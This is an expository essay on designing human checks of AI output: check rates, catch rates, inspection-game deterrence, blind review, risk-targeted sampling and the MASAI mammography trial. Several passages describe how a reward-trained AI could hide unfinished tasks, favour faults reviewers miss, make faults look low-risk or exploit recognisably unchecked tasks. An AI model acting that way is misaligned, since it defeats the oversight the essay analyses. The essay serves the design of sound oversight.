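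Each error found raises the number of checks needed to show that the AI's error rate is below 0.1%. A checker who finds one error needs about 4,700 checks that miss nothing, and a checker who finds three needs about 7,800. When errors are more common, a smaller sample can still give a useful estimate. If 1,000 random checks that catch 60% of errors find 12, the best estimate of the AI's error rate is 2%, with a likely range of 1.0% to 3.5%.

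Overestimating the catch rate makes the bound too low. The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, on a viral disease of cattle, assumes that a blood test detects 80% of infections. On that basis, countries need to test 106 randomly chosen herds to show that fewer than 3.5% are infected. The test detected 83% of infections in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75% to 80% in later field trials. If the Bulgarian figure had been right, 106 clean herds would have shown only that fewer than about 4.7% were infected. A company's bound could be too low for the same reason if it measures its reviewers' catch rate on easy test cases and assumes they do as well on real work.

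Outputs that resemble one another count for less, just as judges with correlated errors do. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the matching correction for animals from the same herd, which works equally well for answers from the same conversation. If people check b outputs from each group, and outputs within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

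1 + (b − 1)ρ

If a reviewer checks 3,000 answers by reading 60 conversations of 50 answers each, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 3,000 checks then give only as much information as about 510 independent ones, so finding no errors would show an error rate below about 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Reading one answer from each of 3,000 conversations would be much more informative, though probably slower.

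When a developer assesses the people who rate AI outputs, the number of judgements it checks also matters more than the share. Liu and colleagues calculate how much an employer loses because it can't see each rater's effort. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, inspecting four times as many of a rater's judgements cuts this loss by about three-quarters. If the rater instead gets a single bonus for passing a threshold, the same increase in inspections cuts the loss by just over half.

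A developer who replaces a model has to start its checks over, because checks of the old model are only weak evidence about the new one. A company that updates its AI every month and wants to show an error rate below 0.1% each time needs thousands of new checks a month.

### Making faults not worth producing

Checks can also prevent faults by making them unprofitable. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources tries to stop someone from breaking a rule. Let g be the gain from an undetected fault and F the penalty for a detected one. Someone who commits a fault gains g with probability 1 − vq and loses F with probability vq. The fault stops paying when the check rate is at least

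v = g/(q(g + F))

If the gain is 1, the penalty is 4 and the catch rate is 0.5, the check rate must be at least 40%. A higher penalty can replace some of the checking, so at a penalty of 19, a 10% check rate would be enough. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent threshold for arms-control treaties.

Avenhaus also applies the idea to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Dodging the fare stops paying once the chance of being checked reaches the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket cost €3 and the fine were €60, inspectors would have to check 5% of passengers. Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual check rate was about right, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before the checks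 began.

Few fines don't by themselves show that ticket checks are failing. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. Similarly, a manager who sees that the people reviewing an AI's work find few deliberate faults may conclude that the reviewers are wasting their time, when their presence is the reason there are few faults.

If an inspector accepts this reasoning and stops checking, people again gain by breaking the rules. In one of Avenhaus's models, inspections sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If everyone followed the rules, every alarm would be false and the inspector would prefer to stop inspecting. People would then gain by breaking the rules, so some keep doing it. The inspector can prevent this by announcing an inspection policy and convincing everyone that it won't change. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel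 and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. For AI oversight, it suggests fixing the check rate in advance instead of lowering it whenever reviewers find nothing.

The check rate also has to be higher where the gain from a fault is larger. With a penalty of 4 and a catch rate of 0.5, a gain of 2 requires checking 67% of outputs, and a gain of 4 requires checking all of them.

### How far this applies to an AI trained by reward

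The formula applies during training even if the AI doesn't understand penalties, because training makes behaviour more common if it earns more reward on average. Suppose an AI that hides an unfinished task earns 1 point more than it would for honest work if nobody notices, but 4 points less if somebody does. If reviewers check 40% of outputs and catch half of the faults in those they check, hiding the task and working honestly earn the same on average. At any higher check rate, training favours honest work.

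But developers can't always make the penalty four times the gain. If raters can only approve or reject an answer, the loss from a detected fault may be no bigger than the gain from an undetected one. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a fault, developers would then have to check every output. A bigger penalty would allow fewer checks, but it would also make mistaken penalties more damaging. If reviewers wrongly penalize 30% of the honest outputs they check, the required check rate with the fourfold penalty rises from 40% to 77%.

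An average catch rate can be misleading too. Suppose reviewers always catch half of the types of fault in the outputs they check and never catch the others. Their average catch rate is 0.5, so the formula gives a checking rate of 40%. At that rate, the AI loses 1 on average from a fault that reviewers always catch, but still gains 1 from a fault they never catch. Training would shift the AI towards the faults they never catch. To discourage every type of fault, reviewers need a high enough catch rate for each one.

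Random selection works only if the AI can't tell which outputs people will check. Suppose reviewers check 40% of outputs overall, but the AI can recognise half of its tasks as ones they never check, perhaps because those tasks come from a different department. Faults on those tasks would always benefit the AI, although the records would still show a 40% check rate. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing what to check after the AI has finished, giving every output some chance of selection, and removing differences in wording or format that could reveal which outputs people will check.

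The formula is less useful once training ends. Finding a fault in a fixed model doesn't change the model unless the developer uses the finding in later training or its behavior depends on how likely checks are. Honest mistakes also continue, because an AI that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can't avoid the penalty by behaving better.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested audits between two AI agents. They prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a trader who proposed deals and a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader earned a reward when the manager approved a deal and was penalized if an audit found a broken rule. In their model, a misleading report stops being worthwhile under almost the same condition as above, adjusted for how much harder it is to write than an honest one. The manager approved few bad deals, whether audits were frequent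 or rare. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of deterrence because the manager also rejected borderline deals that came without claims it could check.

### Why the catch rate matters so much

The table shows how the three requirements change as checks become less effective, using the values from the examples.

| Catch rate | Check rate to keep escaped errors at 1% | Checks to show an error rate below 0.1% | Check rate to make faults unprofitable |
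|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% | 3,750 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 5,000 | 33% |
| 0.45 | Not possible | 6,667 | 44% |
| 0.3 | Not possible | 10,000 | 67% |

Halving the catch rate lets through as many errors as halving the check rate. In the company that checks 83% of outputs, either change would raise escaped errors from 1% to 1.5%. A manager can see from the records that people are doing fewer checks and tell them to do more. But if the catch rate halves because people become less attentive, the records still show that 83% of outputs are checked, and the number of reported errors halves, just as it would if the AI had improved.

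Halving the number of checks makes the estimate of the AI's error rate less precise but doesn't bias it, whereas halving the share of errors that reviewers catch in the work they check makes the estimate too low.

A lower catch rate can also reduce the check rate. In the earlier example from Huang and colleagues, where the AI is right 90% of the time, a worker with a verification ability of 1 does best by detecting 21% of the AI's errors. A worker with an ability of 0.8 does best by detecting 12%, and one with an ability of 0.6 does best by not verifying at all.

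Planting errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Over that range, the company would need to check between 72% and 100% of outputs to keep escaped errors at 1%. A cautious company would assume a catch rate of 50% until it had more evidence.

### Giving checkers evidence from outside the output

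Some errors are invisible to anyone who reads only what the AI produced. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented reference to a scientific paper, which can look exactly like a real one, so a reviewer has to search the literature to tell them apart. The paper cites an estimate that one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. Adding more reviewers, human or AI, won't catch any of these errors if they all read only the same text.

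Li and colleagues also calculate how often to check an AI agent during a long task. If each step has a probability a of being right when the earlier steps were right, the chance that L steps in a row are all right is a^L. To keep this chance above a target, τ, people should check at least once every

L = ln τ/ln a

steps, rounded down. If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, they should check every 13 steps. At 99% reliability, every 68 steps would do. People should also check before any step that they can't reverse, such as deleting a database.

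The catch rate matters even more here because the task has several checks. In a 100-step task with a check every 13 steps, people make eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error 99% of the time, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If each check corrects only 60% of errors, that upper limit rises to 82%.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

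In a blind review, people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This prevents them from copying its answer, but takes as long as doing the work without AI. It also doesn't guarantee better oversight, as the earlier experiment with physicians and malfunctioning diagnostic systems showed.

Blind review may work better when the AI's opinion adds to the human ones instead of replacing them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists examined each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither of the first two had flagged it. The three readings together outperformed conventional screening. The radiologists' readings and the AI's result served as checks on each other, but two radiologists still had to examine every mammogram.

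A company can learn how much blind review helps by using it for only some cases. Suppose it randomly assigns a tenth of cases to blind review, then works out the right answers for a sample from each group. If blind reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors and the others catch 30%, seeing the AI's answer first halves the catch rate. The company could then decide whether blind review was worth the extra time.

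### Targeting checks by risk

Reviewers can catch more errors by concentrating on risky outputs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a risk score flags 1,000 outputs that contain half of the errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the outputs they check, they would find 60 errors by checking the flagged outputs. They would find only 12 by checking 1,000 outputs at random, and would have to check 5,000 at random to find 60.

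But if reviewers check only flagged outputs, they never learn about the other 100 errors. Suppose they also check a random 900 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs and find six errors. Each of those six represents about ten, so the reviewers would have found about 120 errors if they had checked everything. Dividing 120 by the catch rate gives 200, the true number of errors. If they had instead divided the 66 errors they found by the 1,900 outputs they checked, and corrected for the catch rate, they would have estimated an error rate of 5.8% instead of 2%.

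A random sample is especially important when the AI produces the risk score, because the AI may give low scores to the cases it gets wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested a commercial mammography AI on past examinations from Norway. An older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, but the second stayed about the same, at 44.5%. A hospital that knew only about the cancers its radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, even though the AI was no better at flagging interval cancers. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, however, so no reader could have found them all.

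Targeting checks can also weaken deterrence. An AI will learn to make its faults look safe if doing so earns more reward in training. To prevent this, the check rate for unflagged outputs has to meet the inspection-game threshold by itself. A 10% random sample is enough to measure the error rate of a large system, but if each check has a 50% chance of catching a fault, that sample deters faults only when the penalty is at least 19 times the gain.

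### Showing people the AI's view only sometimes

Another option is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the rest, with or without showing them its assessment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) by asking online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

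Agarwal and colleagues first had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each while seeing the AI's probability. When the AI was undecided, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When the AI was fairly confident, they would have done better to follow it. The researchers then tested five designs on a new group. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

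| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's view | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three risk levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its view | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

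The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. In the last two designs, hiding the AI's view did not significantly change accuracy. People can therefore judge uncertain cases independently with almost no loss of accuracy.

Seeing the AI's probability made people work less, especially when the AI was confident, but it barely affected the quality of their own evidence. The clearest effect was on statements the AI confidently rated false, where Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the share people would have got right from their own evidence fell by 2.7 percentage points.

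They also calculate that an ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and those people reported would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the best design in the table. They conclude that asking people for their judgement first would add almost nothing. But these people had already seen the AI's view when they reported their probabilities, so the calculation does not directly test blind review.

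In the two most accurate designs, nobody checks the cases the AI is confident about, which is a serious weakness for oversight. If the AI became confidently wrong about some topic, its users would have no way of noticing. Having people judge a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's view would fix this with little extra work.

People also add less to accuracy as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would judge 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself with web access. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements but raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Letting people decide everything with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities. They suggest that for tasks like this one, the main reason to keep people involved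 will be to measure the AI's errors, since people will correct very few of them.

### A Swedish trial that cut human checking

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a large reduction in human checking of mammograms. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The AI rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

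*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
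|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. False alarms were no more common, with 98.5% of women without cancer getting a normal result in both groups.

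The interval cancers are the best evidence about what the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the AI method passed narrowly.

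The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, should also be treated with some caution. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would otherwise have appeared after more than two years, or never. The AI group may also have included more women with cancer by chance.

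Even so, dropping second readings at random would almost certainly have done worse. If two radiologists who miss cancers independently find 73.8% of them together, each would find about 49% alone. With no AI and second readings for a random 15% of women, they would have found about 53%. Real radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the drop from 73.8% would have been smaller. In the trial, radiologists found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings with AI and 2.4 without, because the AI sent second readings to the women most likely to have cancer and showed radiologists where to look.

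At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test what happens when people stop checking. The results also cannot show whether the radiologists' judgements remained independent, because the radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks. They may have caught more cancers overall while becoming less likely to find the ones the AI had missed.

Screening is also an unusually good setting for reducing human checks. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening, so researchers could count them without relying on the AI or the radiologists who missed them. The researchers also had a single well-defined error to look for, a comparison group and more than 100,000 cases. When an AI gives bad legal advice or writes a misleading summary, there may be no later event that reveals the mistake.

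Even in screening, gathering the evidence took nearly five years. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. Those that use it for everyone no longer have a comparison group. They could keep giving a random sample of women standard double reading, but the sample would have to be large. A sample of 5,000 women would have only about nine interval cancers in two years, too few to detect anything but a very large change.
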